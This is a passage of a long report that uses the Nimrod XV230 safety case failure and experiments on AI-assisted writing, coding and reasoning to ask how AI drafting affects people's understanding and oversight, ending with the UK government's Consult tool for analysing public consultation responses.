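A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its authors might claim that no single fault on an aircraft can start an uncontrollable fire, divide that into smaller claims about fuel, heat and fire detection, and cite a test or inspection for each. Under Ministry of Defence guidance, the evidence should also show that all identified risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

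Under ordinary regulation, officials write detailed rules and companies follow them. A safety case regime instead makes the operator, who understands the system, responsible for finding and managing its risks, according to *MASSC*, a manual from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying. This makes sense only if the operator does the thinking. Several witnesses said the same to Lord Cullen, a judge who investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One of them, a senior railway inspector quoted in Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), called the use of outside consultants "completely ineffective". A report Cullen commissioned suggested that employees who help produce a safety case become more committed to its arguments. Several executives told him they had been surprised at how valuable their employees' input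 was.

These are the opinions of experienced people, and nobody had tested them in a controlled study. In 2020, Habli and others were still asking in *Safety Cases* how, and under what circumstances, safety case methods meet their intended needs, and which research methods could show it.

### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 took on 22,000 lb of fuel from a tanker over Afghanistan. About 90 seconds later, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230*, the crew received almost simultaneous warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke near the tail. They started their emergency drills, sent a distress call and turned towards Kandahar. Six minutes after the first warning, the pilot of a nearby Harrier saw the aircraft explode. All 14 people on board died.

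An RAF board of inquiry concluded that during refuelling, fuel had either overflowed or leaked from a coupling, then flowed backwards onto a hot-air pipe, probably at a gap between two types of insulation. Such pipes could reach 400 degrees. The crew could not get to the fire, and no automatic system covered that part of the aircraft.

The danger had built up over twenty years. The manufacturers fitted the hot-air pipe in about 1969, connected a cooling unit to it in about 1979, and installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. In the Review's executive summary, which a training company reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave describes the safety case as the best opportunity anyone had to notice the danger.

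### How the ministry got a document without the thinking

The work ran from 2001 to 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases and the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts the cost at £400,000.

Haddon-Cave found that almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so they treated the safety case as a formality. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of these was Hazard 73, the risk of fire from the hot-air pipe. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.

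The ministry could have discovered this by reading the reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that the project team "outsourced its thinking". It had put a fairly junior person in charge and signed off BAE's work without reading it carefully. QinetiQ also signed it off, without reading any of the reports.

The project team then had to rate the risks that BAE had left over, and it rated Hazard 73 as "Tolerable". The ministry's own staff therefore misjudged the fatal hazard after the contractor had failed to assess it, although Haddon-Cave said in later speeches that the ministry had "entirely outsourced" the safety case. Army Technology reports that the team's leader, Air Commodore George Baber, told the inquest that they had missed a chance to find the fault because of mistakes in the hazard assessment. So the ministry would have gained little by writing the whole safety case itself if its staff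 had given the other hazards no more thought than this one.

Haddon-Cave also listed a dozen faults he considered common in military safety cases. In one, which he called "archaeology", people writing a safety case for an old aircraft search through decades-old design and compliance papers instead of analysing the aircraft as it is now. Such papers show what the designers intended but not how the parts have aged or how crews use them. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case that somebody should have written when the aircraft was new. They advised starting from operations, where the risks appear.

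Consultants often wrote these documents without ever having examined the type of aircraft. They made them long partly to justify the invoice and partly for what Haddon-Cave called the "thud factor", the impression of hard work that a thick report gives. At RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed. They might have raised the alarm if asked, but this is not certain, because the Nimrod had leaked fuel since the 1970s and people had come to accept it.

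### Haddon-Cave's remedies

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", so that the people writing them would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. Each type of aircraft would have a single Risk Case for its whole life. The armed services and their regulator would write it themselves, with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers. He wanted it to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". A language model could help with most of these qualities, but it cannot make a document home-grown.

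In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) repeated Cullen's view that a safety case should be "an aid to thinking". He said that an organisation that has to outsource should remain an "intelligent customer", which means keeping enough knowledge to question what it buys. He also said he was a great believer in "Mr Awkward at the back of the room", who asks unwelcome questions when everyone else agrees.

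The government accepted nearly all his recommendations and set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. It is harder to tell whether people now think more about risk. Whitehead, Jun and Waterson studied the attitudes of RAF personnel in 2010–11 and again in 2016, and found that fear of litigation, habitual rule-breaking and a shortage of safety expertise had held back change at first. On the twentieth anniversary of the accident, the NAD Group's *Remembering Nimrod XV230* (2026) stated that professional challenge had become an established part of the ministry's daily work, but this was the ministry's assessment of itself.

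### Critics of the Review

Besides outsourcing, the Review blames years of budget cuts and reorganisation that followed a defence review in 1998. Haddon-Cave describes them in a chapter called *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*. The ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. Baber said he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a level of supervision above him. A team under such pressure might have written an equally thoughtless safety case without a contractor.

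Other critics say that Haddon-Cave started the story too late. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a page on a campaigning website, traces the failings to an RAF supply policy of 1987 and accuses him of ignoring the evidence for this. It also defends Baber, arguing that his predecessors should have left him an up-to-date safety case but left him none, so he did more than they had by commissioning one. *The catalogue of lies*, from the same website, argues that proof of serious failings by July 1992 clears one of the two senior officers the Review blamed most. In *CHART and NART*, on a pilots' forum, DV asked whether Haddon-Cave had become "too engrossed in 136 pages of a safety case" to see the bigger picture.

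These writers have firm views about who was guilty. Even if they are right about the dates, the safety case was still as bad as Haddon-Cave found it. But an earlier decline would change what the case teaches. If the ministry stopped maintaining its knowledge of the aircraft in the late 1980s, much of that knowledge was gone before BAE began work, and the outsourcing was partly a result of the loss. An organisation that uses AI to write its safety cases may likewise no longer have enough people to write them well.

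### Whether a correct document would have been enough

The Nimrod is an imperfect precedent for AI because its safety case was wrong, whereas the worry about AI concerns a document that is right but that nobody has thought about. Haddon-Cave concluded that if people had drawn up the safety case with proper skill and care, they would have identified and dealt with the fire risk, and XV230 would have survived. Careful work would have produced both a better document and people who understood the danger. Both were missing, so one cannot tell from the accident which of them mattered.

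Other episodes in the Nimrod's history come closer to that situation. FlightGlobal reports that mid-1980s flight tests of a radar version of the Nimrod, which never entered service, had revealed the danger of fuel meeting the hot pipe. The RAF took no corrective action on the MR2, XV230's version, and later called this "particularly disturbing". Commenting on the board of inquiry's report, Flight International wrote that people had underestimated the threat or "simply forgotten about" it. So the correct finding existed about twenty years before the accident but did not prevent it, though it is unclear how plainly anyone had recorded the finding or who received it.

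In 1998 an RAF review team warned that shrinking resources and steady or growing demands threatened the safety of the Nimrod fleet. People did read its report, but dismissed it as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The report was mainly about staffing, so heeding it would not necessarily have led anyone to the pipe. *MoD rejected fire safety plan for doomed Nimrod* (Smith, 2007) reported that BAE itself recommended a fire detection and suppression system for the bomb bay in August 2004. The ministry thought such a system unlikely to work and rejected the idea. The Review later placed the start of the fire in a different compartment, so the system might not have saved the aircraft.

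People forgot the first of these warnings or never took it seriously enough, dismissed the second and rejected the third, so they could easily have disregarded a correct rating for Hazard 73 too. But the remedy was simple. After the crash, the RAF limited the fuel in one tank and stopped using the hot-air pipe to the cooling unit. One officer with enough authority could have ordered this in 2004 after reading and believing a single sentence about Hazard 73. A correct safety case would probably not have saved XV230 if nobody had read it, but one attentive reader in the right job would probably have been enough, even if nobody at Kinloss had ever discussed it.

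The chance that a safety case prevents an accident is therefore roughly

chance of prevention = *d* × *r*,

where *d* is the chance that the document identifies the hazard and *r* is the chance that somebody with authority then takes it seriously and acts. Suppose that staff who write their own safety case find a given hazard half the time and act on 60% of those they find. They prevent 30% of such accidents. An AI system might find the hazard 90% of the time, but if people act on only 30% of what it finds, they prevent 27%. If they act on 40%, they prevent 36% and AI is the better choice. The figures are invented, but they show how a much better document can leave safety slightly worse. The Nimrod's *d* and *r* were both so low that a competent AI system would very likely have improved on the actual process.

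Unlike BAE, a language model reading the reports for the customer would have no commercial reason to hide unfinished work. A member of the project team could have asked one to list every open hazard and had the answer within minutes. But somebody would have had to be suspicious enough to ask, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ's representatives asked no intelligent questions at the key meetings. When a contractor writes a safety case, its engineers at least learn something about the aircraft and the customer can telephone them, but if a model writes it, there may be nobody for the customer to call.

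Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, describe how safety work can give people unwarranted reassurance. A well-written AI document that is right about most hazards might reassure them more than the Nimrod safety case did, making them less likely to look for the hazard it missed.

### Language models that draft hazard analyses

Researchers are now trying out language models on the analyses that go into a safety case, such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In STPA, engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system. For every control action, they ask whether omitting it, performing it, mistiming it, or stopping it too soon or too late could be dangerous. They turn each danger into a constraint on the system's design or use.

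On the Nimrod, one control action was pumping fuel from the tanker. An STPA team would have asked what happens if the pumping continues after a tank is full. Someone would have had to find out where the excess fuel goes, and a mechanic might have pointed out that it runs back towards a hot pipe. A language model with the right drawings might make this connection more reliably than a tired committee, but people who had made it themselves would have remembered it. Haddon-Cave said that the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call". Anyone who had recently argued about fuel running towards a hot pipe would have had good reason to worry about that rupture.

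*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents free software in which language models carry out STPA tasks. The team tested it on real STPA models that engineers and researchers had built, and reported that it did the tasks with high accuracy and saved engineers time and effort. These results are useful, but they don't show whether the engineers could afterwards explain a hazard or recognise it in an incident report. They might have learned to do so in some of the hours the software saved.

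*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools. The analysis covers the language model, the software that checks its output, the release gate for reports, and the engineer on call. It identifies hazards such as an unlogged model call, a tampered description of the system, and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors. The last is much like signing off the Nimrod safety case with 40% of the hazards open. The researchers derived 29 principles from such hazards and tied each to a specific point in the tool's code where the software can enforce it. Software can more easily stop a report that contains unresolved errors than stop an engineer from approving a correct report without understanding it.

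Other work covers more of the process. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), which proposes a language-model framework for medical devices, cites earlier studies of a safety case for Baidu's self-driving system and of several kinds of hazard analysis. One of those studies is about whether models can automate a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, "without human intervention". A HAZOP is traditionally a meeting in which engineers and operators go through a design together and ask what could deviate from the plan, so automating it without people removes the discussion. The 2026 paper also cites BLEU, which scores a machine translation by how many short runs of words it shares with a human one. If researchers scored hazard analyses this way, a model would lose marks for finding a hazard that the human analysts had missed.

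*LLMs as Judges* (2025) is a step towards having models review safety cases too. A model would at least read the reports, which QinetiQ did not do. But if one model drafts the safety case and another reviews it, the customer's staff may be the only people who could understand the argument. The Nimrod project team shows how little such staff may do when they believe others have checked the work.

Models can also look for "defeaters", reasons why a safety argument might fail. Several of the studies that both papers cite used GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to do this. Kelly complained that organisations often lack people with the skill to challenge a safety case. A model can supply objections with little effort and leave people to answer them. If the project team had received a list of objections to rating Hazard 73 as tolerable, and the rules had required a written answer to each before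 anybody signed, somebody would probably have had to go and look at the pipe.

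## Experiments on what people understand after working with AI

The people who approved the Nimrod safety case had hardly read it, and nobody can find out what they would have known about the hot pipe if they had written the document themselves. Psychologists and computer scientists can test a smaller version of that question by asking volunteers to write an essay or a short program, giving some of them an AI system, and then questioning everyone about what they wrote.

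### Essays written with ChatGPT

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned 54 people, mostly students at Boston-area universities, to three groups of 18. One group wrote with ChatGPT, the second could use any website but no AI, and the third had no tools. In each of three sessions over four months, participants had 20 minutes to answer an essay question from the SAT, the American university entrance test, such as whether true loyalty requires unconditional support. They wore a headset that recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG), and an interviewer questioned them afterwards.

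After the first session, none of the 18 ChatGPT users could correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had finished minutes earlier, while 15 of the search-engine users and 16 of the people without tools could. Sixteen of the people without tools considered their essay entirely their own, compared with nine of the ChatGPT users. Three ChatGPT users said none of their essay was theirs.

The gap in quoting shrank in the second and third sessions. Four ChatGPT users failed to quote correctly in the second session and six in the third, compared with two in each of the other groups both times. With 18 people per group, these differences could easily be due to chance. By then participants knew the interviewer would ask for a quotation, so ChatGPT users could apparently remember a sentence when they had a reason to.

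Eighteen people came to a fourth session, in which the researchers reversed the conditions. Of the nine who had used ChatGPT and now wrote without tools, seven quoted their new essay correctly. Only one of the nine who had written unaided until then and now used ChatGPT could do so, although all nine were returning to a topic they had written about before. People's ability to quote an essay depended on how they had written that essay. Three sessions with ChatGPT did no visible harm to people's memory of an essay they then wrote themselves, so the poor recall looks like understanding that never formed rather than a loss of skill. Kosmyna and colleagues' abstract nonetheless reports higher recall among the people who moved to ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with these counts.

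All nine people from the unaided group recognised all three questions they had answered in the earlier sessions, but only three of the nine former ChatGPT users did. This less noticed result may matter more to organisations, because staff who don't recall dealing with an issue before will not think to search the archive for it. The evidence is only suggestive, since each group had nine people and the questions may have interested some more than others.

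Kosmyna and colleagues found the strongest connections between brain regions in people without tools and the weakest in ChatGPT users, and took the weaker connectivity as a sign of reduced mental engagement. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticise the study's size and statistics. They calculate that a design like this needs about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, and say the team ran up to 1,000 statistical analyses without clearly explaining how it guarded against false positives. They also argue that weaker connectivity can reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation, and that search-engine users quoted as well as people without tools, even though they too relied on an outside tool.

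They also doubt that reciting one sentence demonstrates understanding. The interviewers had also asked participants to summarise their essay's main arguments, which is a better test, but Kosmyna and colleagues reported no results for that question. A planner has little need to recite the plan, so the essay study leaves open the main question of what people understand after working with AI.

### Programs and the people who made them

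Programming lets researchers ask better questions, such as what a piece of code does, why it is there and what would happen if somebody changed it, and then check the answers. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior software developers. All used the programming language Python every week, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Some had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request, and the others had no AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

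According to Anthropic, the AI company that published the research, the developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI users finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be chance, so a large difference in time spent on the work does not explain their lower scores.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

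| How the developers used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Handed over the whole task | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 |
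| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The seven developers who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well as those who worked without it. Those who kept asking it to repair their code took the longest and learned the least. But the developers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations might have scored well anyway.

The two developers in the first row got finished code and questioned it until they understood it, and they did better than the average of the people who wrote everything by hand. Their approach is also the closest in these experiments to that of a company that lets AI draft its supply plan and keeps 40 hours for arguing about the draft. Two people are far too few to show whether discussing a draft can replace writing it, but a larger trial that assigned people to work this way would not be hard to run.

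Shen and Tamkin tested whether people had learned to use a tool, which is closer to a skill than to knowledge of a particular piece of work. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked people about their own code. They had 54 computing students at two American colleges build a web version of a tic-tac-toe variant in which each player places two symbols per turn. One group had a coding agent, an AI system that edited their files directly. The other had an AI chatbot that gave only short generic snippets, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

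The students did not know they would be questioned afterwards. The researchers asked each of them up to 12 questions tailored to their own code. For some, students had to recognise what was in the code, and for others they had to explain what a snippet was for or predict what would happen if it changed. The agent users had built a more accurate game in less time, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on these questions, which is conventionally a large effect. They did worse on three of the four types of question, all except predicting the effect of a change, which is arguably what a planner most needs to be able to do when a supplier fails.

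Balepur and colleagues then simulated something like that emergency. The students had 20 minutes to add new features to their game, including another way to win, with only the limited chatbot to help. The agent users did slightly better, but they had started from better code, and the advantage reversed once the researchers adjusted for this. So the better code roughly made up for their poorer understanding of it. A company that gets a much better plan from AI might likewise cope about as well as one that wrote its own, at least when the surprise is modest.

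Students who knew more about web programming still understood their code better, whichever system they had used, so a veteran probably learns more than a trainee from reading an AI's draft. But novices who used the agent handed in code as accurate as that of experts who used it. As with memos, a teacher or employer who looked only at the code could no longer tell the two groups apart.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) asked 35 participants, including students, academics and professional developers, to write one short Java program by hand and another with a chat model. Each participant did both, so differences in ability matter less. For a third program, they read only the description. The researchers then planted errors in the two programs and in a finished version of the third, and asked the participants to find them. On average,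 participants were 20% faster with the code they had written themselves than with the code they had generated, and found 11% more of the errors.

This resembles the job of a manager who has to check an AI's draft. The loss of understanding is modest, and part of it may come from participants having spent less time with the generated code, since they programmed significantly faster with the model. Those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task lost more. Only 36% of participants said they understood their own code better than the generated code, so many of those who understood the generated code less well may not have noticed.

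*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) tested whether such a gap grows with time. The analysis covered 55 students who were taking or had just finished their first programming course. They wrote three small functions using either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT users scored 89% on the code and the search users 69%. But on ten questions about the work, the ChatGPT users scored 41% and the search users 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%. The scores fell by similarly small amounts, so the difference arose while the students were working.

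### When people expect questions

Oertel and colleagues hid the purpose of their study, partly because of three earlier experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 people. People who handed part of a task to a tool did better on the task but worse on a surprise memory test. When they had to use the tool but knew that a test was coming, the memory loss almost disappeared. The ChatGPT users who learned to expect the interviewer's question about quotations fit the same pattern.

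If this carries over to offices, a simple remedy is for the chief executive to announce that anyone who submits a plan will have to answer questions about it in person, without notes. Such a warning doesn't always work, since Shen and Tamkin's developers also knew about their quiz and still fell behind. Perhaps a warning gets people to remember what they have produced, but not to work out how something unfamiliar functions. The researchers had also encouraged the developers to work as quickly as possible, as many employers do.

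Several studies found no loss. In one of the earliest, cited by Bergh and Vassar, AI helped Python beginners write better code and made no significant difference to what they retained, either immediately or a week later. An experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues, cited by Oertel and colleagues, found no major difference in comprehension, but with only 21 participants it could easily have missed a moderate one. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people read existing code with or without AI and then answered four questions. They averaged 3.22 correct answers with AI and 3.23 without, but most scored near the maximum, so the questions were too easy to reveal much. These participants also used AI to help them understand something, while those in most of the other studies used it to produce something, and using AI to understand plausibly does less harm.

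### Summaries and searches

Senior people in organisations read more documents than they write. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments, with 10,462 participants in total, in which people learned about a topic from either a language model's summaries or ordinary web search links. Those who read the summaries came away with shallower knowledge, even when the core facts in both sets of results were the same.

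In one of the experiments, people wrote advice based on what they had learned, and 1,501 others rated it without knowing how the writers had done their research. The raters found the advice based on AI summaries less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it (infoDOCKET, 2025). In a news release from his university, NMSU, Yun says this is because search "forces you to pose queries, compare sources and synthesize", while a language model provides the result of that effort.

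Text can convey facts fairly well, as it did here, but the readers lacked something they seem to have gained elsewhere by fitting the facts together themselves. In the experiments by Kosmyna and colleagues and by Bergh and Vassar, the groups that used web search also remembered more than the ChatGPT users did. A search engine finds the material but leaves the user to combine it, so combining may be the part that people should keep doing themselves.

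There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to a ministry or a company. First, PsyPost notes that Melumad and Yun's participants were paid the same however good their advice was, and people with a stake in the result might read a summary more carefully. Second, a busy official without an AI summary would often read nothing. QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading it, and even shallow knowledge of it would have been much better than none.

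### Accepting wrong answers

Oversight capacity also requires people to notice when a document is wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave of the University of Pennsylvania tested this with short reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Participants solved seven such puzzles, and some could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set it to give the correct answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, with a confident explanation each time.

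In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to the chatbot, which they consulted on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed it 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People without AI solved 46% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71% of the puzzles on which it was right and 32% of those on which it was wrong, whether or not they had consulted it.

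The 80% figure overstates how many people the faulty chatbot misled, because many of them would have given the same wrong answer without it. If the people who consulted it were as good at puzzles as the group without AI, about 54 of every 100 would have been wrong on their own. With the chatbot, 80 were wrong, so it misled about 26 who would otherwise have been right, which is still a lot.

Whether access to such a chatbot does harm on average depends on how often it is right. If it is right a share *q* of the time, the expected score is

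71*q* + 31.5(1 − *q*),

which exceeds the 45.8% that people achieved alone once *q* is above 0.36. Current models are right far more often than that on puzzles like these, so most people would do better with one. Shaw and Nave grant that deferring to a better reasoner can be sensible. But following the machine without checking gives an organisation no protection in the cases where it is wrong. If people see the system succeed month after month they may check even less, and the formula leaves this out because it treats their behaviour as fixed.

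The participants also seemed unaware of the danger. Those with the chatbot were more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), although about half of the information it gave them was false. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous review of this research submitted to a 2026 conference, cites a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI users at every skill level overestimated how well they had done, and those who knew more about AI were more overconfident.

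In their third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave gave one group more reason to check the chatbot's answers. People in this group earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. When the chatbot was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed it slightly more often when it was right, so they had become better at judging its answers, not just more suspicious of them. They still solved only 46% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% when they worked without it.

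Few organisations could match these conditions. A planner may wait a year to find out whether an assumption was right, and a safety engineer may never find out. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds per puzzle, a deadline closer to ordinary working life. It lowered people's scores but made no clear difference to how readily they followed a wrong answer.

### Designs that make people think first

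Another approach is to use a cognitive forcing function, a feature of a tool or procedure that makes people think analytically before they can rely on advice. For instance, it may ask them to commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such features reduced people's reliance on wrong AI recommendations significantly more than explanations did. This is evidence against the hope that an AI-written plan need only be well explained, and it fits the experience of Shell's planners, whose well-argued scenarios had little effect until managers had to work with them.

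Organisations may not want to adopt this remedy, because people tended to prefer and trust the designs with which they performed worse. Balepur and colleagues' students likewise preferred the coding agent even though they reported understanding less. Managers who choose software by asking staff which version they like will therefore tend to pick versions that leave staff understanding less. Most of the benefit of forcing functions went to people with a high "need for cognition", a psychologist's term for enjoying mental effort. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, such people were already better at resisting wrong answers.

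AI can also help people learn. Bergh and Vassar cite a study in which beginners with ChatGPT scored higher on a test of computational thinking than a control group. In another, by Wang and colleagues, students who worked with an AI agent achieved more, with less mental effort, than students who learned together using conventional software. However, Bergh and Vassar also cite a meta-analysis of AI in programming education, which found that students with AI worked faster and performed better on their tasks but had no significant advantage in what they learned or how easily they understood it.

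*Cognitive Debt* summarises an argument by the philosopher Andy Clark, who uses the board game Go as an example from outside the classroom. After AI programs began to play unfamiliar strategies, human players became more inventive and explored moves they had long neglected, instead of just copying the programs. Go players have good reason to understand an unfamiliar move, because they must play their next match without the program. Someone who submits a quarterly report usually doesn't have to show later, without AI, that they understood it.

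AI may also affect how hard people try on the next task. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 349 people solved 11 fraction problems with an AI assistant available and then three more without it, while 318 others solved all 14 on their own. The researchers first gave both groups a few easy problems to exclude people who lacked the basic skill. Once they were working alone, the people who had used AI persisted less and did worse. They couldn't have forgotten fractions in the course of 11 problems, so it is more likely that they had become less willing to struggle. That can happen far faster than the loss of skill that researchers have reported among doctors, so an organisation whose AI system fails during an emergency could have this problem on the first day.

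### From one person to a team

In almost all of these experiments, participants worked alone for an hour or two on a task someone else had invented, often with a model that is now well out of date. They had nothing at stake. The results support the expectation that someone who has AI produce something will usually know less about it than someone who made it by hand. They give little idea of how much an organisation loses, because an organisation does not need every member to understand everything.

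Researchers who study software teams have begun to treat the problem as one of team understanding. Oertel and colleagues cite Storey, who uses "cognitive debt" for the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system. They also cite a focus group of 22 people who described it as the risk that an organisation accepts responsibility for something it does not fully understand, and who distinguished this from declining skill. In a review that Oertel and colleagues also cite, Tavantzis and colleagues call for studies that measure what teams understand as well as what individuals do. Researchers would also need to ask team members what their colleagues know, because a quiz about the plan would not reveal this.

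Shaw and Nave's results allow a rough calculation of how a team might do at catching errors. Suppose that five people each consult an AI's draft and that each has a 20% chance of rejecting a wrong claim in it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them objects is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67.

If rewards and feedback raise each person's chance to 42%, the team's chance rises to 93%. A committee of fairly credulous people could therefore be a good safeguard, as long as the one who objects speaks up and the others listen.

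The calculation fails if the five do not judge independently. They have all read the same fluent paragraph, and when its error is also the natural first guess, they will tend to miss it together. In the worst case the team does no better than one person, at 20%. Each may also assume that somebody else has checked, as happened with the Nimrod. The committee could guard against this by having every member write down the main risks they see before anyone opens the AI's draft. This would be a forcing function for the group, and it would show members where they disagree while they can still act on it.

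## Public consultations read by software in the United Kingdom

Before a British government department changes a policy, it often publishes its proposals and invites anyone interested to comment. Departments run 500 to 600 of these consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials can count multiple-choice answers in minutes, but answers people write in their own words take far longer to analyse, and departments have begun to use AI to do it.

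### What officials could learn by reading

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team usually analyses consultation responses by hand. A few people read some of the responses and list the recurring themes. They train the rest of the team to understand each theme in the same way, and the team then reads every response and marks the themes in it. The final summary shows how often each theme appeared. *Definitions, digital, and distance* (Freeguard) quotes an estimate that 30,000 responses take about 25 analysts three months.

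A count of themes leaves out most of what people wrote. Suppose a beautician, asked about a plan to license lip fillers, replies that her clients will buy the filler online and inject each other at home. Her reply adds one to the count for "unintended consequences". A minister who sees only the count doesn't learn about this specific way the policy could fail, but the analyst who read her reply does, and may remember it when somebody drafts the rules on enforcement.

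Analysts also learn by arguing about the list of themes. When they decide whether complaints about price and complaints about access are one theme or two, they work out what the dispute is about, much as Feldman's policy analysts did. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) looked for studies comparing lists that separate human teams had drawn up from the same responses. It found none, and suggested this was probably because researchers need to agree on a single list.

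British courts require public bodies to conscientiously take the product of a consultation into account when they make a decision, under principles from a 1985 case that the Supreme Court confirmed in 2014. According to the Consultation Institute's *AI in consultation analysis*, this means that decision-makers must genuinely engage with what people said, and a summary that misreports them breaks the rule even if it looks complete. However, ministers have always relied on summaries because none of them could read 30,000 letters.

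Many officials were not reading the responses even before the software, because their departments outsourced the analysis. DSIT's *Consult*, the official record of the government's AI tool, describes this as "very common", and the Incubator for AI's *Consult* puts the price at up to £100,000 per consultation. In those cases the contractor's staff learned from the responses and the officials got a report, as the Ministry of Defence did with the Nimrod. If software replaces the contractor, the officials lose little, and they may gain something if the software lets them search the responses themselves.

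### How Consult works

The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built Consult as a chain of instructions to a language model, at first OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model adds background about the policy to each consultation question and sorts the answers into those for and against the proposal. It then extracts themes from batches of answers, merges duplicates and rewords the themes in neutral language. Officials edit the resulting list, and the model then assigns each answer to one or more themes, with a reason for each choice. Officials review the results on a dashboard, where they can filter the answers and read the originals.

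The Scottish Government was the first to use Consult on a live consultation, which was about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Its officials put a good deal of thought into editing the themes. They met to discuss what to merge, split or add, and divided a theme about "all protected characteristics" into one for each characteristic, because they knew which decisions the analysis had to inform. They first saw three example answers per theme, then asked for more and got ten. They found the work demanding, and each round was as hard as the last. Users of the Department for Transport's similar tool also regularly wanted to talk to a colleague before changing a theme.

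Afterwards the Scottish officials concluded that they should have made fewer changes to the AI's themes. Many answers that didn't fit their final list did fit themes they had cut from the AI's original long list. They advised other departments to trust the tool's themes more. If departments follow this advice, they will probably get a more complete list and spend less time discussing what belongs on it.

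### The F1 score and what it compares

The evaluations mostly report F1, a score for how closely two sets of labels match. Suppose that an official assigns four themes to an answer and the tool assigns five, and that three of them are the same. Precision is the share of the tool's themes that the official also chose, which is 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is the share of the official's themes that the tool found, which is 3/4 = 0.75. F1 combines them:

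F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

A perfect match scores 1. The evaluators calculate F1 for each answer and then take the average.

The second large user was the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales. The third large use was in a consultation on disability benefits, where 125 people checked the tool's work for the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025).

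| Consultation | What people checked | F1, tool against people | F1, people against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | All answers from about 2,000 responses | 0.76 | Not tested |
| Independent Water Commission | A sample from over 50,000 responses | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
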